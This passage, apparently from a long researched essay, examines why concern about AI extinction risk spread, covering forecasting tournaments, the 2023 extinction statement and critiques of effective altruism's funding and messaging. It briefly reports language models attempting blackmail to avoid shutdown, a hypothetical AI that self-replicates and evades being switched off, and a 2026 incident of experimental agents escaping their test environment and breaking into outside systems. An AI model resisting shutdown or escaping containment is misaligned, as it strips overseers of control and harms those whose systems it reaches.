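### Researchers who saw the same systems and stayed calm

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same language models and did not change his mind. He thinks they are a poor guide to future AI because they learn mainly from text, have little grasp of the physical world and cannot really plan. In 2024 he wrote that people should have some idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling machines much smarter than humans. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that tries to build AI with an internal model of how the world works.

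LeCun expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of system than today's language models, one whose designers can build in goals and limits and improve them gradually, much as engineers made jet engines safe. He also argues that the wish to dominate others comes from human evolution and doesn't necessarily accompany intelligence. Hinton finds this too optimistic and points to experiments in which language models tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. They disagree about what existing systems are and about whether a better one would be dangerous. A more impressive language model is evidence mainly about the first question.

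The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks people overrate language models, but he also thinks that unreliable systems in wide use are a danger of their own. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he went through the transcript of a television interview with Hinton and disputed many of its claims, though he had earlier signed the same letter as Bengio.

Surveys of ordinary researchers show a similar pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts surveys moved their forecast for advanced AI 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have convinced the field that powerful AI was closer without convincing the typical researcher that it was more dangerous. Someone deciding which problem to work on may still choose AI risk just because they expect powerful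 AI sooner.

### Four months of paid debate

People's stories of changing their minds are a poor measure of how well arguments persuade, because people choose which stories to tell and we can't observe what they would have believed in 2023 without GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers forecast threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

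Participants made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams, explained their reasoning, read other people's and revised their numbers. The organisers paid cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent April and May 2023 on it. The two studies had similar results.

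| Study and question | Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Collaboration, 2023: AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In the tournament, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. Measured as a ratio, the experts went from 12 times as worried as the superforecasters to about eight times. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, advised against putting much weight on the smaller gap. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he told 80,000 Hours that news about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts, and that persuasion had been "largely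 a wash".

The experts' median may also have fallen because of which experts dropped out. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Participants offered several explanations for why so few people changed their minds. Feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, and by then one participant had forgotten the reasoning behind it. Teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and another participant said no comment thread had ever changed his beliefs. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk. A superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the exchange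 resolved nothing.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They write that the result would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, and makes more sense if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. People can do that with less risk of embarrassment when a forecast won't be checked for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it, since someone who expects a danger to arrive in 2045 should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

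### Eighty hours with the other side

The participants may not have taken in each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander, discussing their failure to agree in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many were new to the case for AI risk and that a couple of months, with a dozen other questions to answer, was too little time for even a clever person to absorb it.

The adversarial collaboration addresses much of that. In the tournament, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the EA community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series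 of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The two groups also held about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant.

At the end, the sceptics and the concerned group could each state the other's best arguments about as well as the other group could. The sceptics still thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is extremely hard. The concerned group still thought that nobody knew how to give a powerful machine the right goals, and that competition would tempt companies to take risks.

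Five sceptics raised their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but mostly not because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously since the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted more of the risk to scenarios in which AI takes control but many people survive, which the study did not define as an existential catastrophe. One gave no reason. Only one mentioned something that looks like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

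Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for the source of the disagreement. The groups almost agreed about capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. Their estimates of danger over the next thousand years were also close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause one of a range of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

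This stemmed from a difference in what people counted as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted any forecast that depended on a long chain of theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that large mammals had vanished from most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. An argument about AI that takes one of these starting points for granted will do little to persuade someone who starts from the other.

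### What the sceptics said would move them

Sceptics who gave little weight to theory said they would respond to a demonstration. Participants said one of the most informative events would be METR or a similar evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Karger said this would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%, though sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Several more years of progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned group.

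Even so, the participants expected this event, whichever way it turned out, to close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. A very confident sceptic therefore has to expect to stay a sceptic, but we can't infer much from this about how they would react if the surprise came.

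General progress in AI seems to matter less to sceptics than a specific demonstration of danger. The participants did not expect to learn much about existential risk from most advances in AI's abilities, or from its economic effects in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report that, after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were asked to suppose that general AI had arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still below the 2% that AI experts gave without that assumption.

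The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided a partial test of whether demonstrations change minds. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so its participants had argued about language models that few members of the public had used. The collaboration began just after the release of GPT-4, with sceptics drawn from the same tournament. Despite the striking advance in AI between the two, these sceptics were still not afraid of it, and their median forecast was only 0.10%.

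Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions with known answers. It found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

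The scores don't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, some of which were about energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

By 2026 forecasters seemed to expect more impact from AI than they had a year earlier. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the answers of 264 people who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The same people answered both times, so the change didn't come from new participants. But about three-quarters of them changed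 their rating by no more than a point, and the scale measures importance, which could be good or bad.

Experts connect AI's importance with its danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. An expert who switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should therefore think this outcome five times as likely, even without hearing a new argument about danger.

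### People without a settled view

This doesn't show that arguments are useless. The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly and had thought about their reasons, and both sides argued back. If both cases are persuasive, their effects can cancel out, which wouldn't happen to someone who read *Superintelligence* and no reply to it.

Medians would also hide rare conversions, which could have been enough to build the movement. Tallinn, for example, was one of many readers of Yudkowsky's blog. If an argument completely convinces one person in 50, the median person's view does not change, and a study of 11 sceptics will probably include no converts. But at that rate 100,000 readers would include 2,000 converts, and the whole EA movement had only about 6,500 active members in 2019.

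Studies of other subjects suggest that people can change settled views. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with an AI that answered conspiracy believers' particular reasons produced a large and lasting drop in belief. Those conversations could rely on established facts about past events, but there are no such facts about a possible future extinction. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on various topics reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

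Members of the public change their minds about AI risk much more easily, but perhaps for the wrong reasons. The institute asked several hundred people online to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When the institute showed the same people a short list of known probabilities of rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

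A few reference numbers cut the public's estimate by a factor of 600,000, whereas four months of debate among specialists had at most halved one. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained, which suggests that they had meant "very unlikely" all along and did not know how to express it as a figure. The drop should therefore not be taken as a sign that people had been persuaded. In surveys like this, people who give a high percentage may not be very afraid, and they may change their answer a lot without much thought.

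A public debate in Toronto in June 2023 was closer to how most people encounter the subject. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side before the speeches, and slightly fewer did afterwards. People who buy tickets for such a debate are hardly typical, but the vote is a reminder that there are good arguments against concern as well as for it, and that the arguments against are sometimes more persuasive.

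### The statement on extinction

By the spring of 2023, many AI researchers had become more worried, but few knew how many of their colleagues had too. The letter that Bengio signed in March did not show how many were worried, because it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who feared extinction but thought a pause was impractical had a good reason not to sign, and Hinton did not sign it.

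On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. The idea for the statement came from the student who had warned Bengio's group in 2013. LeCun did not sign, but Hinton and Bengio headed the list of more than 350 signatories, which also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

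The organisers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk said they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The 2015 open letter had not mentioned extinction, whereas the 2023 statement mentioned it in the first line. Nothing in the statement would have been new to a reader of Bostrom, but famous researchers were now willing to sign it. Hinton and Bengio were willing largely because of what language models could do.

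Some people on the list were already worried before GPT-4. Russell had warned about superintelligent AI since 2014, and Altman and Shane Legg had expressed fears before ChatGPT was released. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people changed their minds because of GPT-4.

For people outside the field, the statement was evidence of a kind Karnofsky had asked for in 2011 and never quite got, a public endorsement from people who ought to know. It could persuade someone who couldn't judge either the arguments or the systems. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had also treated other people's opinions as evidence. One of the questions they found most informative was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information. But Hinton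 and Bengio were reacting to systems that everybody could see, so someone who becomes more worried because of GPT-4, and then again because Hinton is worried about it, may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

The visible shift in opinion helped reassure one concerned participant in the collaboration, which ended the day after the statement came out. The participant had halved their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public awareness that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", very probably the same statement. The participant thought powerful people were more likely to slow down now that so many of them admitted the danger.

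## Do money, messaging and institutional interests explain the shift better?

Hinton and Bengio were the first names on the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but a non-profit organisation collected the signatures and published it. Throughout the movement's history, donors paid for institutes, charities recruited students, and organisers chose which causes newcomers would hear about first. Several critics think these efforts explain why AI risk became a priority better than arguments or progress in AI do.

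### A public face and a core

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that AI was one of the main concerns of the movement's leaders from the start, so they never really shifted towards it. In her account, they became more open about this concern around 2016.

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, read the movement's online discussions for four years without joining in. She collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter of those she analysed came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages and traced grants from funders to recipients. She did not interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with each other.

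Gleiberman concludes that two versions of effective altruism used the same vocabulary. Her clearest example is "impartiality", which in the movement's popular material meant that a child in another country matters as much as a child nearby, an idea that came from Singer. Among committed members, it meant that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now. To newcomers, "cause neutrality" meant choosing malaria nets over the local animal shelter, while to committed members it meant choosing AI safety over malaria nets. Because the words stayed the same, each step seemed to follow from one the recruit had already accepted. She calls this a "credibility bridge" and thinks that people who cross it are being indoctrinated.

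But any good argument also leads people from something they accept to something they didn't expect. If distance in space makes no moral difference, people can reasonably ask whether distance in time does. The process would be dishonest if leaders hid where it led, so Gleiberman's case depends mostly on her evidence about what they told the public and what they told each other.

Part of that evidence is a marketing idea. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, with a large audience at the top, a small core near the bottom, and followers, participants and contributors in between. The centre's levels measured how involved people were, and Gleiberman adds causes to them, with poverty at the top and AI at the bottom. She has some support, since analysts of the movement's 2017 survey wrote that poverty was "most relatable to newcomers" and that AI became more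 appealing with time. They were describing what members had already done, but an organisation that knew of the pattern could have used it to recruit.

### Testing the "bait and switch" charge

The most damaging document is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. A high-school student noticed that the organisation soon to become 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right. The leader said the organisation should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity arose.

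Others gave similar advice. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA", because sending money to Africa was the only thing immediately recognisable as good. Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, agreed that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said his fundraising organisation, Raising for Effective Giving, prioritised long-term causes but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

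The public record from the same years is more mixed than these remarks suggest.

| Date | What the public could easily see | What members wrote to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Beckstead gives interviews about ending poverty | Beckstead writes about existential risk; the Felicifia exchange takes place |
| 2012 | 80,000 Hours has a web page on Bostrom's institute among its causes | MacAskill writes that newcomers often move from poverty to existential risk |
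| 2013 | Thiel and Tallinn speak beside Singer at the first EA Summit | Yudkowsky values the rest of EA only for drawing people to existential risk |
| 2015 | MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* is mainly about poverty; Singer's new book ends with a chapter on existential risk | Yudkowsky and Alexander advise against making AI the public face |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy announces that AI risk is a priority | A MIRI employee suggests leading with subjects such as biosecurity |
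| 2019 | A guide for local groups warns them not to mention only poverty and animals | Members discuss "symbolic" donations to poverty charities |

Some veterans reply that all the causes were on the programme of the 2013 summit, and that only the outreach changed later, when 80,000 Hours and the introductory material became openly longtermist. Gleiberman partly agrees, describing the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". The forums were public, but few people who watched a talk about malaria nets would have gone looking there for a discussion among utilitarians. In his chapter, Singer presented existential risk as a subject for the more philosophical members and told readers not to mind if such discussions led in strange directions.

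The charge is therefore fair about emphasis but overstates the concealment. Some leading members did recommend putting poverty first in public for tactical reasons, and some newcomers felt tricked, though others did not. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, learned at a conference in Oxford that the core members mostly put the far future first. He found their reasoning sound and was happy with it, but the gap between the public message and the core's opinions reminded him a little of "a conspiracy or a church". Another member took several years to come round to existential risk but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched".

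Members also argued about the tactic. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan complained about writers who gave only to MIRI but used poverty examples in their introductory articles, and urged effective altruists to name the cause they thought best. By 2019 the guide for local groups warned that recruits might feel misled. These disagreements make a single agreed strategy unlikely, but they also show that the problem was real enough for members to want to fix it.

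Gleiberman goes further, concluding that the founders considered reducing poverty "merely a first step in converting new recruits". Her documents do not establish this. Yudkowsky held something like that view, but he did not found GiveWell, Giving What We Can or the Centre for Effective Altruism. Karnofsky was looking beyond proven programmes, and told GiveWell's board in January 2013 that he had never believed they were the only way to do the most good. But eight months earlier he had published a long attack on the Singularity Institute, which would have been odd if he was recruiting for its cause. And most of the leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2017 had started out working on poverty or animals.

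MacAskill is a better example for her. While promoting his 2022 book, he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold", and that he had tried to make the case that would have convinced him ten years earlier. But in 2012 he had already written approvingly that new effective altruists "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". He may have respected the arguments before he accepted them, but readers of the 2022 account would not have guessed how well he already knew them.

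Gleiberman chose her documents by starting with major references to the movement and following their links, giving priority to posts by leaders and posts about outreach. This is a good way to find out whether anyone recommended a public face, but it doesn't measure how many members agreed or how often organisations followed the advice. She writes that she has no doubt effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good, which sets her argument apart from the cruder versions politicians later adopted.

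### Why the message changed when it did

If leaders had always cared about AI, something other than their opinions must have led them to speak about it more openly around 2016. By then they could cite Bostrom's book, the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference, and AlphaGo. A strategist who had kept quiet because the subject sounded crazy would have had less reason to stay quiet. Gleiberman's explanation therefore depends on persuasion or progress in AI to account for the timing.

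In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that mass media garbled the movement's ideas until people thought it was only about earning money and giving it to GiveWell's charities. He preferred longer conversations with fewer people. The centre then concentrated on people already deeply involved, and Gleiberman thinks this meant recruiting those predisposed to the views of the movement's core. If she is right, some of the rise in concern about AI after 2017 came from a change in who joined and stayed.

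By 2022 members were discussing which message worked best. Alexander pointed out that someone under about 50 might personally be killed by AI, so there was no need to bring up people in the distant future. MacAskill replied that the movement should promote "a diversity of memes that we believe" and develop the ones that caught on. Gleiberman infers from this that the philosophy was decoration, since "longtermism" and "existential risk" led to the same activities. That inference doesn't hold, because two different arguments can support the same action, and people can honestly choose the one their listener is more likely to accept. But the discussion confirms that leaders thought hard about marketing, which Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, called crucial to the movement's success.

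### Four channels that built the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) were less interested in what leaders secretly believed than in how the field keeps going. In *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, they argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Their method was to observe the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, lists the four channels they identified:

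- **Career advice and forums.** Newcomers learn which problems matter and how to get a job working on them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* now presents this work as a career in itself, in which people write courses, match beginners with mentors and run events.
- **Forecasting.** Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events that nobody has seen, which makes an unfamiliar danger easier to discuss and compare with others.
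- **Research papers.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a good example. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits it with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. It set out five problems, such as how to stop a system from causing side effects or cheating its reward signal, and a student could work on any of them without believing that AI might kill everyone.
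- **Prizes.** Gleiberman found a contest that offered students up to $15,000 for an essay about Ord's book on existential risk, and another that offered five prizes of $100,000 for blogs about effective altruism and longtermism. FTX's foundation funded the second contest, which seems to have ended when the company collapsed.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes advice from an online forum, gets a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the same forum after work. These channels reinforce one another. A forecast makes a career in the field look urgent, and someone who takes it up may write papers that later forecasters cite.

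*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the risk of an epistemic monoculture, in which people rely on trust and reputation and rarely hear from serious outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar point about researchers who built their own institutions outside universities. They escaped some of academia's bad habits, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

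It is harder to tell how much these channels contributed to the belief itself. Cancer researchers also have careers advice, conferences and prizes, and nobody concludes that these cause their concern about cancer. A more useful test is whether the channels let unwelcome results through, as forecasting has done at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, yet it published the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk from AI. Those estimates did not visibly lower the priority, since effective altruists rated AI risk higher in 2024 than in 2022. Researchers cannot tell from observing forums whether members weighed the result and rejected it or ignored it. Interviews might show this, and by May 2025 Ahmed was presenting early findings from some (UC Santa Cruz, 2025).

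### The older ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace the ideas much further back. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an especially optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the belief that machine intelligence will transform history), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), the rationalists' ideology, effective altruism and longtermism.

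Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build general AI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the people building it have kept many of the eugenicists' prejudices, so their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use words like "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test, instead of one meant to know everything.

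Some of the claimed links between eugenics, transhumanism and effective altruism are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association. Pablo Stafforini set up its Argentine chapter in 2003, as Gleiberman found, and later worked as MacAskill's research assistant at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

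But these ideas were already in place by 2003, so they cannot explain by themselves why AI risk rose so much after 2014. They also don't explain why Wiener, Karnofsky or Hinton became worried, since none of them needed to want to live forever or settle space. In a note on the paper, Globaia points out that its claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build general AI, and that not everyone associated with them holds all of these views. On that narrower reading, the argument may say a good deal about why companies want to build such machines, and much less about why people who used to give to malaria charities came to fear them. (Whether an ugly ancestry would make a belief false is a separate matter.)

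This paper and the one by Ahmed and colleagues both appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in the issue's introduction that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science. The critics, then, also have a network with its own institutes and journals, which researchers could study by the same methods.

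### Did money lead or follow?

Critics usually say that effective altruism's funding grew as it turned its attention to the far future, a history Gleiberman disputes. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* describes a modestly funded Oxford project about poverty and factory farming that grew until its affiliates were directing over $400 million a year. It says Ord and MacAskill began using the word "longtermism" during that growth. This timing could suggest that the money changed the movement's priorities.

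Among the leaders and the largest donors, concern about AI risk mostly came before the money. Tallinn and Karnofsky both accepted the danger before they committed money to reducing it. Many ordinary members also supported work on AI risk by 2014, when there were hardly any jobs in it.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that philanthropy in the style of effective altruism lets rich people repair their reputations, because it treats giving as a strategic investment and discourages questions about whether the economic system that made them rich does harm. This may explain why billionaires like effective altruism, but not why they would choose AI over malaria. A donor who mainly wanted to look good would surely buy bednets. Yudkowsky and Alexander assumed roughly this when they recommended poverty as the movement's public face.

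Money probably came before belief for many people who joined later. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says the grantmaker's team exists roughly to increase the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes, now mostly from AI. The team has funded 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, university groups and training programmes. Gleiberman found that Open Philanthropy had offered lecturers about $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach university courses on effective altruism or longtermism. She also describes a 17-year-old who, within a year of joining, had received a $50,000 fellowship, a university scholarship and a grant to leave school early and study in Oxford. A teenager in that position might well have found the arguments convincing, but would also have found them awkward to reject.

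Status could have had the same effect without any money. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a longtime member, wrote that far-future effective altruists were, with many exceptions, "better informed and cleverer" than those who worked on poverty. In 2020 another member wrote that nearly all the smart effective altruists they trusted seemed to favour longtermism, and that they felt "a vague obligation to join in too". If institutions were driving the shift, one would expect this kind of half-convinced agreement, although the same member also found longtermism well argued. Nobody has counted how many people felt this way.

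The collapse of FTX in November 2022 provides a rough test of whether money explains the shift. FTX's foundation had been funding AI safety and other long-term projects on a large scale. If members' priorities simply followed the grants, their concern about AI should have fallen, or at least stopped rising, when the money disappeared. Instead, AI risk had risen to equal global poverty among members' priorities by 2024. The test is far from conclusive, because ChatGPT came out in the same month, Open Philanthropy kept giving, and an unknown number of disillusioned members left.

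Data on the wider field suggest that funding and research often don't grow together. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, funding came before publications. The interpretability figure probably overstates how independent research is from money, because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers and their salaries don't count as grants. The paper also finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. With that money available, the field would not be small now even if effective altruist donors had lost interest in it.

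### The political attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Donald Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* and argued that the administration was motivated by fear of falling behind China.

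Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. They interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. If so, it had not worked by late September, when they cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

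A hoax requires people who don't believe what they are saying. Gleiberman, one of the movement's most thorough critics, concluded that its members do believe it, and Tallinn and Karnofsky were giving their reasons in private emails years before there was any legislation to influence. Sacks's phrase is closer to a testable claim, because effective altruist organisations do share funders, staff and aims. But so do the groups behind most causes, including the companies and investors who want less regulation.

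The most detailed accusation appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. The story begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, two members of Congress from different parties introduced bills on AI. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI had given the letter organisational support.

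Wang connects these events to effective altruism mainly through people's pasts. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley held that post. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money to a political group funded largely by Anthropic through another organisation. He had also worked at an institute that promotes technological progress, which does not suggest that he wanted to slow it down. Both members of Congress had also accepted donations from Anthropic.

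These facts show that people with effective altruist connections helped to organise a letter and that the organisers had not hidden their support, but not that anyone had planned the campaign in advance. To show that, Wang would need evidence such as a message or meeting note from before the incident that set out what to do. The incident was a failure of OpenAI's own systems, and the bills may have followed it so quickly because legislators often have drafts ready and wait for an event that will draw attention to them.

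| Claim | Best evidence | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading members wanted poverty to be the public face | Their posts from 2011 to 2015 | Several people gave this advice |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism steered recruits towards the core | Its funnel model and outreach guides | A deliberate plan to deepen involvement |
| Funders pay to bring people into AI safety | A grantmaker's own description | A coordinated effort, openly stated |
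| Non-profits helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier* | The public credit they received | Open coordination on one letter |
| Effective altruists planned the 2026 slowdown campaign in advance | Past jobs, forum accounts, donations and shared funders | Personal and financial ties |
| Donors use effective altruism to repair their reputations | The benefit they would gain from it | A possible motive |

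### Too close to the companies?

The administration accuses effective altruists of wanting to hold AI companies back, but other critics complain that the movement has helped those companies too much. Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems.

There is plenty of evidence that effective altruism has close ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many effective altruists now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, according to Scribner, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, identifies as an effective altruist. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela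 Amodei.

People inside the companies can argue that somebody careful should be there when important decisions are made. But they have salaries and often shares that depend on the company's success, and they may worry about losing influence if they object too strongly. *Pacing the Frontier* shows that working there has not silenced them. It also shows the limits of their influence, because they were asking the government for a slowdown that their own employers had not delivered.

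Financial interests alone would lead different parts of the movement to favour different outcomes. An Anthropic employee gains if AI grows quickly, while someone at a campaigning non-profit may keep their job only as long as donors find AI frightening. Both would lose something if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Career interests therefore probably help keep AI at the top of the agenda now, whatever put it there. They give people more reason to overestimate AI's importance than to agree about what to do about it.

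### What effective altruists reply

Effective altruism's representatives have mostly answered the attacks by denying that the movement has a single focus or leader. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes that AI safety gets the most emphasis but says it would be false to equate it with effective altruism, because global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, says the movement has no leader and that this is good, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

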